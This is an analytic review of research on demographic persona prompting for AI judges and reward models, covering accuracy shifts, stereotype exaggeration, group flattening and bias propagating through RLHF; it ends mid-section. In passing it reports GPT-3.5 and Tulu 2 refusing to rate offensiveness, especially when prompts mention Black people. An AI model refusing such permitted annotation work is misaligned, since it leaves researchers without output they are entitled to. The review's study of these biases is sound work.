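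Race is still a weak predictor of whether a model will agree with a particular person. Alipour and colleagues tried to predict when a model would choose the same label as a rater. Gender, race and the collection together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.015, on a scale where 0 means the predictors are useless. The figure rose to 0.213 after they added the label itself, how much raters disagreed about the text, how readily the rater took offence and how closely the rater agreed with others in the group. Even after they accounted for all of these factors, the odds of an exact match were about 11 percent lower for Black raters than for White raters.

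### What adding a profile does

Adding a profile brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups it named. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it brought five closer, left two unchanged and moved five further away.

Adding a profile raised the base models' s by 0.014 on average. These models spread their probability almost evenly over the five answers, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that their mode accuracy, which gives vague predictions no credit, also rose, by 0.032. The gain still doesn't justify using base models as judges, because without a profile, instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models, more than five times the gain from the profile.

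Larger models were better judges but no easier to steer. Among instruction-tuned models, the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.85 with s, but across all 23 models it correlated at only 0.016 with the change a profile made. A judge can misread a comment, which makes it less accurate for every group, or it can miss how one group's reaction differs from other groups'. Larger models seem to misread fewer comments but to be no better at recognizing how groups differ.

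The average effect for instruction-tuned models is near zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles moved the models' judgments closer to those of White raters, men, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, but further from those of Black and Asian raters, women and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, which fits the results for race well but those for education poorly.

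The loss for Black raters was 0.033, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 0.048. Profiles with two attributes did not repair it:

| Profile (instruction-tuned models) | Change in s, all tasks |
|---|---|
| White man | +0.009 |
| Black man | −0.019 |
| Black woman | −0.036 |

Most of the harm was in offensiveness ratings, where the loss was 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and 0.087 for Black women, the largest effect in the study. A loss of 0.087 is like moving about a third of the judge's probability one step further from the group's answers. On intimacy, the loss was 0.018 for Black raters, and no other group had a reliable loss. On politeness, none of the profiles naming women, Black people or Asian people did any harm.

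In instruction-tuned models, the gains were less robust to rewording than the losses. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profile written as an interview, with the race or age stated in the model's own turns. Profiles then hurt the instruction-tuned models for all 16 groups, including those that had gained before. Base models still improved for all 16.

### Shifts that don't follow the real differences

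In the instruction-tuned models, the induced shifts often differed from the group deviations they should have matched (ratings run from 0 to 1):

| Task | Profile | Group deviation | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | White | −0.001 | +0.051 |

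Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the matching profile shifted the judges' ratings by about one and a half times that difference. Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, yet the judges rated them as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports that, in 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, men gave higher ratings than women, averaging 1.77 against 1.58 on the five-point scale. If that difference is real, the woman profile moved the judges' ratings in the wrong direction.

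Overshooting only partly explains why the Black profile did so much damage, because the effect also depends on the judge's unsteered default. If the default exactly matched the average rater, it would be 0.052 too low for Black raters, and a shift of 0.080 would leave it 0.028 too high, which is an improvement. If the default was already 0.10 too high for the average rater, it would be 0.048 too high for Black raters, and the same shift would leave it 0.128 too high. On averages alone, this shift does harm whenever the default is more than 0.012 above the average rater. The instruction-tuned judges' offensiveness ratings moved away from the human ones as they rose, so their errors for Black raters came from the default as well as the profile.

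To remove any error the profiles share, the next table subtracts the White figures from the Black and Asian ones, and the men's from the women's:

| Task | Comparison | Real difference | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black − White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| | Asian − White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| | Women − men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
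| Politeness | Black − White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| | Asian − White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| | Women − men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | Black − White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| | Asian − White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| | Women − men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

This changes some of the verdicts. On politeness, the instruction-tuned models gave lower ratings as an Asian person than as a White person, by nearly the right amount. The error was that both profiles pushed the ratings up, which made the Asian profile look reversed. The Black profile's effect on politeness is reversed relative to the White profile's, though it had looked merely too weak. On intimacy, the models approximately reproduced the difference between Black and White raters.

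The judges have some information about these groups, but it is patchy. The instruction-tuned models got the direction right in six of nine comparisons and the base models in five, while guessing would get four or five right. Two of the real differences are also too small to take seriously.

The comparison also only partly supports the argument by Occhipinti and colleagues that instruction tuning introduces the asymmetry between groups. In the matched pairs, profiles start to hurt some groups only after tuning. But the base models already rated comments as more offensive when answering as women than as men, and they already reversed the difference between Black and White raters on politeness. Tuning made both errors larger. Most profiles also lowered the base models' offensiveness ratings, which helped because those ratings started too high, whereas after tuning most profiles raised them.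 These movements, shared by most profiles, may account for much of the difference between base and tuned models.

### Why the politeness scores improved anyway

Profiles raised the similarity scores on politeness even though they conveyed little about the groups. Without a profile, the judges rated the emails far less polite than people did (0.38 on average, compared with 0.58), so almost any increase in a judge's ratings brought it closer to almost any group. The more a profile raised a judge's politeness ratings, the more the judge's similarity to the group improved (r = 0.75). On offensiveness the correlation was negative (r = −0.93), and it was nearly as strong among judges given the same profile.

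Only 5 of the 11 gender and race profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real deviation, and this count overstates the judges' accuracy. Based on the instruction-tuned models' shifts, three of the five were for men, women and White women, whose real ratings were within 0.005 of the overall average. The other two were for Black raters and Black men, whose real deviations were 0.028 and 0.050, but the judges' ratings moved by only 0.003 and 0.005.

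A developer could have corrected the same error without mentioning any group. Adding 0.20 to every politeness rating would raise the judges' average to the human average.

### How far to trust these results

Many of the Black and Asian references consisted of a single rating. To see how much this mattered, Occhipinti and colleagues resampled the raters and the judges together 2,000 times. The loss for Black women on offensiveness stayed between 0.051 and 0.132 in 95 percent of the samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who rated what. The direction of the effect also stayed the same for 14 of the 16 groups when they scored only the judge's top answer.

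The researchers took each rating from the probabilities of the option letters, not from a written answer, so even a model that was about to refuse would have produced a rating. Refusals probably don't explain the results, because the letters held at least 99.7 percent of the probability in every instruction-tuned model, and adding a profile barely changed that when the models rated offensiveness. But the researchers didn't compare these probabilities with written answers. When Sun and colleagues used written answers, GPT-3.5 and Tulu 2 often refused to rate offensiveness, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people. A judge that reasons in writing before rating might also behave differently.

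All three tasks are in English and involve judging a quality of a single text. None involves predicting which of two responses someone would prefer, which is what preference models usually have to do.

### Other tests of the same idea

Sun and colleagues also found that naming a group had no consistent effect. Mentioning race helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' offensiveness ratings but did nothing for GPT-4, and it made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings.

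Schäfer and colleagues compared demographic profiles with placebo profiles that gave a person's height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoyed. The placebos changed the ratings by a similar amount, and sometimes by more, especially on offensiveness. They still think the demographic profiles had a more systematic effect, because the size of the change depended on which group the prompt named. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt. A judge's ratings may also change with a profile just because the prompt is longer.

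Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available attributes on five small open models and measured agreement with individual raters. Their results partly conflict with those of Occhipinti and colleagues. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race cut one Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that improved agreement, and it did so for two models.

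This conflict may come partly from the choice of measure. Raising ratings overall improves s a lot when the judge's ratings are too low, but it doesn't help the judge tell a polite email from a rude one, which matters heavily for agreement with individual raters. The models and wording also differed. Kamruzzaman and colleagues had more success with toxicity, where the best profile beat no profile in four of the five models. But the best profile was picked from 255 possible combinations of eight attributes, so it would look good partly by luck.

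Newer commercial models have not solved the problem either. Mehrotra and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and reported that persona prompts gave the most variable results of the prompting methods they tried and often the worst. Their detailed figures are for GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The table gives its error in estimating each age group's average rating, in percentage points:

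| Task | Raters' age | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 18–34 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| | 35–49 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| | 50 and over | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Politeness | 18–34 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| | 35–49 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| | 50 and over | 11.5 | 12.9 |

On both tasks, the profile improved GPT-5.2's estimates for the groups it already estimated best and worsened them for the group it estimated worst. Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar pattern for race. The changes are small, however, and people aged 50 and over supplied only about one in twenty of the politeness ratings.

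### Earlier experiments with profiles and personalised judges

Models that are now obsolete had the same problems. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave profiles to 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance on an issue. In the most extreme case, the profiles changed more than 80 percent of a model's predictions. The largest gain in accuracy was 8 percentage points, and models whose predictions changed more didn't reliably improve more.

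Only two of the seven datasets came with the raters' own demographic details. For the other five, Beck and colleagues used profiles of people who had rated different texts, and accuracy sometimes rose anyway. On one set of news comments, for example, InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 76 to 79 percent. Knowledge of the actual raters can't explain this gain, because the profiles described other people. The researchers prompted the model with five profiles for each text and took a majority vote, so part of the gain may have come from asking five times.

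Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested a task closer to what preference models do. They gave a judge a description of a real person and asked which of two answers that person preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 73 percent of the time on PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbot conversations from people in 75 countries, and 63 percent of the time on American opinion surveys. People given the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three online workers was right 63 percent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62 percent of the time.

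Dong and colleagues also asked the judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or higher, it was right about 90 percent of the time on PRISM and 80 percent on the surveys, but it was that certain in only 12 percent of PRISM cases and 16 percent of survey cases. GPT-3.5's ratings were not useful, because its confident answers on the surveys were no more accurate than its others.

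GPT-4 could be highly certain while knowing little about the person. In a further test, the researchers cut the description down to its least informative detail. On the surveys, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63 to 59 percent, and the number of confident answers fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM, its accuracy stayed at 73 percent, and it was still confident in 92 cases and right in 88 percent of them. There, it was probably choosing the response that most people would prefer, which it could do without knowing who was asking.

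## What does a persona do to a reward model?

You can compare an AI judge's ratings directly with people's, but a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. A persona can therefore change every score without changing how the responses rank.

A persona can also change a preference without reversing it. Suppose it changes two responses' scores from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.8 and 1.4. The chance that a rater would prefer the first response falls from 73 to 60 percent. A system that keeps the top-scoring response would still choose the first one, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap, so it would favor that response less strongly.

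Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found a clear example of equal shifts cancelling out in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on Reddit users' votes for legal advice, then added short sentences to the start of the responses. When they added "I am a woman" to one of two identical responses, a model built on Llama 2 (2023) preferred that response 99 percent of the time. When they added it only to the worse of two different responses, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. When they added it to both responses, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

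A persona in the prompt matters only if it suits one response better than the other. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or White, or as female or male, and used requests where this shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model answered each prompt, and Skywork scored each response under both versions of the prompt.

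The table shows how much the average score of the same response rose when the prompt changed from Black to White or from female to male.

| Prompt the response was written for | Black to White | Female to male |
|---|---|---|
| White or male | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| Black or female | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The average of each column, about 0.24, is a shift that all responses share, so it cancels when two responses are compared, leaving only the difference between the rows. If a response written for the White prompt and one written for the Black prompt tied under the Black prompt, the first would typically lead by 0.18 under the White prompt, which corresponds to a 54 percent preference for it. The same calculation for gender gives 57 percent. Most of the change in scores therefore didn't affect the model's preferences, and the rest changed them only slightly.

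These prompts described the person asking for help or the person the request was about. They contained no instruction to judge responses as that person would, which is what persona steering tries to make a reward model do.

### Which groups reward models match without a persona

In 2024, Yang tested whether personas brought seven open reward models, all now outdated, closer to the groups the personas name. Yang compared the models' answers to 493 Pew survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups, using the 0-to-1 similarity score based on the earth mover's distance. For PRISM, the collection of feedback on chatbot conversations, Yang used a distance measure that ignores the order of the answers.

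How well the scores matched people depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, similarity to all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two Pythia models. But the models tended to match the same groups best. On the Pew questions, the rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67. The best-matched people lived in the American South and had less formal education. The models matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly.

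The agreement was much stronger for some attributes than for others:

| Attribute (Pew questions) | Rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

The models ranked income groups fairly consistently, but not racial groups. On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

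Several models with no real opinions could also rank the groups in the same order, so a shared ordering doesn't prove that the models share opinions. If a model's scores barely differ between answers, every answer gets a nearly equal share, and the model looks most similar to the most divided groups. Comparing each group's answers with equal shares would show how much of the 0.67 this explains.

A related problem is that the shares depend on the scale of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 put the answers in the same order but become 37, 33 and 30 percent. Training fits the scale to raters' choices between ordinary responses, but that scale may not suit survey answers.

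Scales also differ greatly between models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared scores for pairs of sentences about occupations, identical except for the gender of a pronoun. The average gap was 0.002 in one model and about 27 in another, so they compared models only by which sentence scored higher. Some of the differences Yang found between models may reflect their scales rather than their preferences.

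The defaults seem to come partly from the language models underlying the reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the original language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

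### How much steering changed

Yang next added personas to the Pew questions, using 12 attributes and the three prompt forms: a biography, an instruction to portray someone and a survey question answered in advance. The paper reports 180 demographic groups, but its list of attributes has only about 60 categories. The total probably counts each category three times, once for each prompt form.

Yang used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the similarity scores with and without a persona. The test ranks the changes from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of the increases and decreases separately. If a persona has no consistent effect, the increases and decreases should each account for about half the total rank sum. The last column below comes from the published test statistics.

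| Prompt form | Effect size | Split of the ranks between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0.086 | 55% to 45% |
| Instruction to portray | 0.148 | 59% to 41% |
| Survey question answered in advance | 0.064 | 54% to 46% |

All three effects are statistically significant (p < 0.001), even though the splits are close to even. The effect size r relates to the test's z-score, which measures how surprising the split would be if only chance were at work:

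z = r × √n

The published figures fit n = 3,451, which is seven models times 493 questions. This gives a z of about 3.8 for the survey form, a value that chance would rarely produce. With 100 comparisons, the same effect size would give a z of 0.64, which is indistinguishable from chance. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but all seven models answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

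This effect size measures how consistently the similarity scores moved in one direction, not how far they moved. If a persona raised the score by 0.0001 on every question, the effect size would be about 0.87, but the change would have no practical value. The published effect sizes also have no sign, so they don't show whether personas helped. Yang's separate ranking suggests that they usually didn't, because most models matched the groups better without a persona. Personas seemed to have very little effect on Beaver, the larger Pythia and DeBERTa.

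If n is 3,451, Yang must have combined the groups before running the test, with one value for each model and question. Personas that helped some groups and hurt others would then seem to have little effect. Occhipinti and colleagues found that effects offset each other this way in AI judges, so the small overall effects don't rule out larger effects on particular groups.

### Stereotyped text

Yang also used StereoSet, a test that gives a short context and three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one unrelated to the context. Without a persona, two of the seven models, Ultra and LLMBlender, preferred the stereotyped text. Beaver, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia chose all three about equally often. A model that chooses irrelevant text as often as relevant text may not understand the sentences well enough to have a preference about stereotypes.

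Yang repeated the test with personas on five of the models. The table shows how often the results were statistically significant in each direction.

| Model | Toward stereotyped text | Toward text that contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 73% | 0% |
| LLMBlender | 92% | 0% |
| DeBERTa | 0% | 72% |
| Pythia (smaller) | 2% | 38% |
| Pythia (larger) | 22% | 8% |

Yang concludes that personas made Beaver and LLMBlender reward stereotyped text more, made DeBERTa reward it less and barely changed the two Pythia models. But the paper describes the test in two ways: as a comparison of each model's choices with and without a persona in the main text, and as a comparison of how often a model chose stereotyped text with how often it chose the opposite in the table's caption. The hypotheses in the table fit the caption.

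If the caption is right, the table shows the models' preferences with a persona, not how the persona changed them. This matters most for LLMBlender, which already preferred stereotyped text without a persona. Beaver and DeBERTa had no clear preference without one, so a real change is more plausible for them whichever description is right.

Combining different kinds of stereotype can also hide a model's preferences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran StereoSet without personas on 27 models, 16 of them built specifically as reward models. The table shows how often one of the reward models, an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, preferred text that contradicts a stereotype over text that fits it. The percentages are converted from the log-odds in their paper.

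| Kind of stereotype | Preferred the text that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Gender | 36% |
| Profession | 42% |
| Race | 57% |
| Religion | 60% |
| All combined | 49% |

The combined figure makes the model look neutral because its preferences in different categories cancel out. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models reliably preferred gender stereotypes, and none reliably preferred the opposite. For race, seven leaned toward stereotypes and seven leaned toward the opposite. A persona could increase a model's gender stereotyping and reduce its racial stereotyping without changing the combined figure.

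Wording that mentions no group can also change the results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, one model's preference for text that contradicts stereotypes fell from 59 percent to about 45 percent. Yang compared persona prompts with prompts that had no added text, so some of the changes may come from the extra words rather than the persona. A placebo, such as the profiles with star signs and house numbers that Schäfer and colleagues gave to AI judges, would help separate the persona's effect from that of the extra words.

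### Newer models and ordinary responses

Yang's results may also be weak evidence of how reward models treat ordinary responses. The models scored answers such as "A very good thing", which followed a survey question and a numbered list of options, but reward models mostly learn from full replies to users. A persona that doesn't change a model's scores on a survey question might still change them when the model compares two pieces of advice. Yang found no reliable effect of question format on the rankings, but checked only one question.

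*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on full responses. Each of its 2,830 questions came from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those requirements and another that avoided them. The reward models, including some that write out their reasoning before choosing, had to pick the one that met them.

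The best model was right about 76 percent of the time without any information about the user. A model could do better than chance without guessing what the user wanted, by picking the response that was better in general. Human raters scored the responses that ignored the user's requirements at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for general helpfulness, compared with about 4.9 for the others.

Ma and colleagues then added up to ten of the user's earlier questions to the prompt, and accuracy fell below the level the models had reached with no profile. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and often rose above that level. The history contained useful information, but the reward models couldn't use it in raw form.

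An AI judge has also become more accurate when given a description of an individual user. *P-GenRM* (2026) inferred a persona from each user's history and gave it to a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that accuracy on PRISM rose from 52.0 to 58.3 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

Both studies used information about individuals, which is much more specific than a demographic profile. Neither study gave a current reward model a demographic persona and compared its choices between full responses with those of people in that demographic group.

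### From the scores to the trained model

A persona's effect on a reward model could grow when developers use the scores for training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers an ideal form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the odds of the trained model giving one response instead of another are:

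new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / λ)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and a persona leads the reward model to score the more stereotyped one 0.3 points higher. The reward model then predicts that 57 percent of raters would prefer that response. The trained model gives it 57 percent of the time if λ is 1, and 95 percent of the time if λ is 0.1. A system that keeps only the higher-scoring response would choose it every time.

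This could happen even if the persona were accurate and 57 percent of the group really preferred that response. Faithful steering of the reward model therefore wouldn't prevent within-group flattening in the model it trains. The size of the effect may differ in practice, since real training only approximates the ideal case.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) followed a deliberate bias from preference data through reward models to language models. They asked language models to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then altered the preference data to favour recommendations that matched the person's apparent gender, trained reward models on it, and fine-tuned language models on the responses that these reward models scored highest.

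Adding more bias to the data made the final models recommend jobs that fitted gender stereotypes more often. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. The added bias had much less effect when the reward came from a weighted list of specific behaviours, because no item on the list directly rewarded matching a stereotype.

Demir and colleagues found a similar problem without adding any bias. They started with a small language model fine-tuned on conversations that mentioned no people, then trained it with Skywork's scores. Their method compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so the shared shift of about 0.24 had no effect, but the preference for responses written for a particular group remained.

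The trained model became more helpful but also treated groups less equally. Before training, Skywork gave similar scores to responses written for one group and responses written for the other with the gender or race words swapped. After training, Skywork clearly preferred the responses written for the group. Changing the rewards to discourage such differences slowed this shift but didn't stop it. The experiment didn't include a model trained with a reward model that ignored race and gender, so it can't show exactly how much of the change came from Skywork's sensitivity to them.

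Image generators can change in a similar way. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimizing images for a reward model's scores shifted the race and gender of the people shown, even when the prompt specified neither.

These experiments make it likely that a language model would also learn any stereotype that a persona added to a reward model's preferences. This is an inference, because none of them involved training a language model on scores steered to represent a group. Tests of the reward model alone may not predict well how a language model trained on its scores would behave. Across six reward models, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the language models trained on the reward models' scores.

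## Why would a stereotype stand in for the group's real views?

A model answering with a persona can rely on associations that differ from the group's real views, because people exaggerate what makes a group distinctive, outsiders write some of the text that names it, and models invent details when they have few facts. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than comparing two responses, so it is better evidence of possible failures in preference models than of actual ones.

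### How little a demographic label predicts

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much raters' characteristics explain their ratings. For each of ten datasets, they fitted a regression that gave every text its own baseline and predicted people's ratings from attributes such as age, gender and education. Three of the datasets also included raters' attitudes. For comparison, they ran a similar regression on votes in the 2012 American presidential election.

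| What people judged | Variation explained by their attributes | Variation explained by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44% |
| Offensiveness of comments | 2.9% | 29% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 20% |
| Toxicity (attributes include attitudes and habits) | 10.6% | 24% |
| Presidential vote (attributes include attitudes and habits) | 72% | – |

The toxicity figure is the highest of the ten, and the lowest is 0.5 percent. The politeness and offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, the collection that Occhipinti and colleagues used to test AI judges.

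A faithful persona should typically shift ratings by the square root of the share of variance explained, measured in standard deviations. For offensiveness this is √0.029, or 0.17. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, knowing all of a person's recorded attributes should typically move the expected rating by about a sixth of a point. A profile that moves a judge's rating by half a point will usually move it too far, even when the direction is right.

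The regression may understate how well a label can predict ratings of a particular text, because it assumes that an attribute shifts every rating by the same amount. If women rated comments about women as more offensive than men did, and other comments as less offensive, the two effects could cancel out.

Hu and Collier also gave language models the attributes of 600 real respondents to the election survey and had them predict answers to 21 questions. The models did best on questions where the attributes were informative. One of the best models, Tulu 2 70B, captured about 81 percent of the variation that a regression trained on real answers could explain. But where attributes explained less than 10 percent of the variation, the models' predictions often explained none of it. These models are obsolete, but a better model wouldn't change the small shares in the table, which are a fact about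 people.

A weak label explains why a strong reaction to a persona is usually a mistake, but not why a model would react strongly.

### Distinctive answers count for too much

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Stereotypes* that people give too much weight to the traits that most distinguish a group from others, because those traits come to mind first. For example, people tend to picture Florida's residents as elderly. Only about 17 percent are over 65, but that is the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States.

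In one version of their model, the weight of each answer depends on how much more common it is in the group than in a comparison group:

weight = (share in the group / share in the comparison group)^θ

Each believed share is the real share multiplied by its weight, then rescaled so that the believed shares add up to 100 percent. The exponent θ sets the strength of the distortion, and beliefs are accurate when θ is 0.

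Suppose 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of another hold an opinion. With θ at 1, the weight for holding the opinion in the first group is 10/2, or 5, and the weight for not holding it is 90/98, or about 0.92. Multiplying each weight by the real share gives 0.50 and 0.83, so the believed share is 0.50/1.33, or about 38 percent. The same calculation for the second group, with the ratios inverted, gives 0.4 percent.

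| θ | Believed share, first group | Believed share, second group | Believed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.9% | 20 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.4% | 37 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.1% | 77 |

With θ at 2, people would think most of the first group hold an opinion that only one in ten of its members holds.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea with cartoon children in coloured T-shirts. All participants saw the same 25 girls, 13 in purple and 12 in green, for 15 seconds. Some saw them next to boys with the same mix of colours, and others next to boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. When the less common colour was distinctive, 46 percent of participants thought it was the more common one, compared with 35 percent when it wasn't. Beliefs about a group therefore depended partly on the group shown beside it. The effect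 varied across samples, appearing in the expected direction in five of six with designs like this one and in three of five with a more complicated design.

They also compared what Americans believed about liberals and conservatives, or about the two parties, with people's own answers. The believed gap between the groups was larger than the real one in 109 of 111 comparisons. It also tended to be larger when answers at the conservative end of the scale were more distinctive of conservatives, which supports this explanation over a general tendency to exaggerate.

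The formula can't reverse a difference on a question with two answers. If an opinion is more common in the first group, its ratio is above 1 there and below 1 in the second group, so its believed share rises in the first and falls in the second. If the opinion is equally common in both groups, every weight is 1 and no gap appears. On a scale with more than two answers, the two averages keep their order as long as the ratio rises steadily from one end to the other. Otherwise, a rare extreme answer could pull one group's average past the other's.

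Overweighting therefore fits the cases in which a model moves in the right direction but too far. It doesn't fit the question on retirement income, where most models reversed the difference between Catholics and atheists. It also doesn't explain why some models produce a divide where the real groups agree.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory to six language models from 2023 and 2024. They asked the models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political questions, and used a simplified equation from Bordalo and colleagues:

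believed average = (1 + γ) × group's real average − γ × other group's real average

If γ is the same for both parties, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one. Human guessers had an average γ of 0.44, so the gap they believed in was about 1.9 times the real one. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, which makes the believed gap 2.2 to 4.3 times the real one. On a questionnaire about moral values, one model had a negative γ, so it understated the gap, and another had a γ close to zero.

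The averages hide large differences between questions. A positive γ shows that a model exaggerated but not why, since any cause of exaggeration would produce one. As in the research on people, the wording is ambiguous, because a question about a party could be read as asking about its politicians. Finally, Jeoung and colleagues asked the models about groups instead of giving them personas.

A language model doesn't recall examples the way a person does, so it isn't obvious why it would share this human habit. It may learn the exaggeration from what people write. Writers have more reason to mention what sets a group apart than what it shares with everyone else, so text about a group may overrepresent its distinctive opinions.

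### Text about a group and text by its members

Most writers don't state their race or gender. When a text contains "a Black woman" or "a blind person", the writer may be a member of the group or an outsider describing it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that a model prompted with such a label will therefore sound like an outsider describing the group.

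To test this, the researchers collected written answers from 3,200 people. For each of 16 identities, members of the group answered as themselves and outsiders imitated them. Four language models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators', which gave 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

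When asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society, the models were reliably closer to the imitators in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The pattern was less consistent for the other identities. On political questions, the pattern appeared in more than half of the comparisons for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but in less than a third for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

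The researchers suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are often discussed by others. Another experiment partly supports this explanation. Names much more common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the models closer to what Black men and women wrote about themselves than the labels did. This makes sense if names tend to appear with their owners' writing and labels with writing about a group. But the names of White men and women helped less, even though "White person" had produced the clearest resemblance to outsiders.

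When judging whether a message was toxic or rephrasing something positively, the models resembled outsiders no more than they resembled group members. Of the study's tasks, these are the closest to what preference models do. Identity made little difference to human or model answers on them, so the models had little to get wrong. But the researchers used only a few short texts and tested only race and gender. Occhipinti and colleagues used thousands of texts and found that profiles did harm when judges rated offensiveness.

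Text by members of some groups may also be scarce. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East. A shortage of local text would produce this pattern, but so would poor-quality text or later training that favours Western views.

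Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that models flatten the differences within a group. On almost every measure, 100 answers from a model were less varied than 100 answers from members of the group. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

They attribute this to how models learn to predict text, which they argue rewards the most likely output. This is probably not the whole explanation. Text prediction uses the same logarithmic penalty as reward model training, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. Suppose 60 percent of writers agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.95 has a penalty of 1.23. Predicting text should therefore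 preserve disagreement, at least when the model has learned who disagrees.

Later training is a more likely cause, because optimizing for a reward can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. The researchers suspect this happened in the GPT models. Another model, trained on data without moralising responses, still gave flat answers, but it had also been fine-tuned, so its answers don't show what text prediction alone would produce.

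### What people see and what others expect

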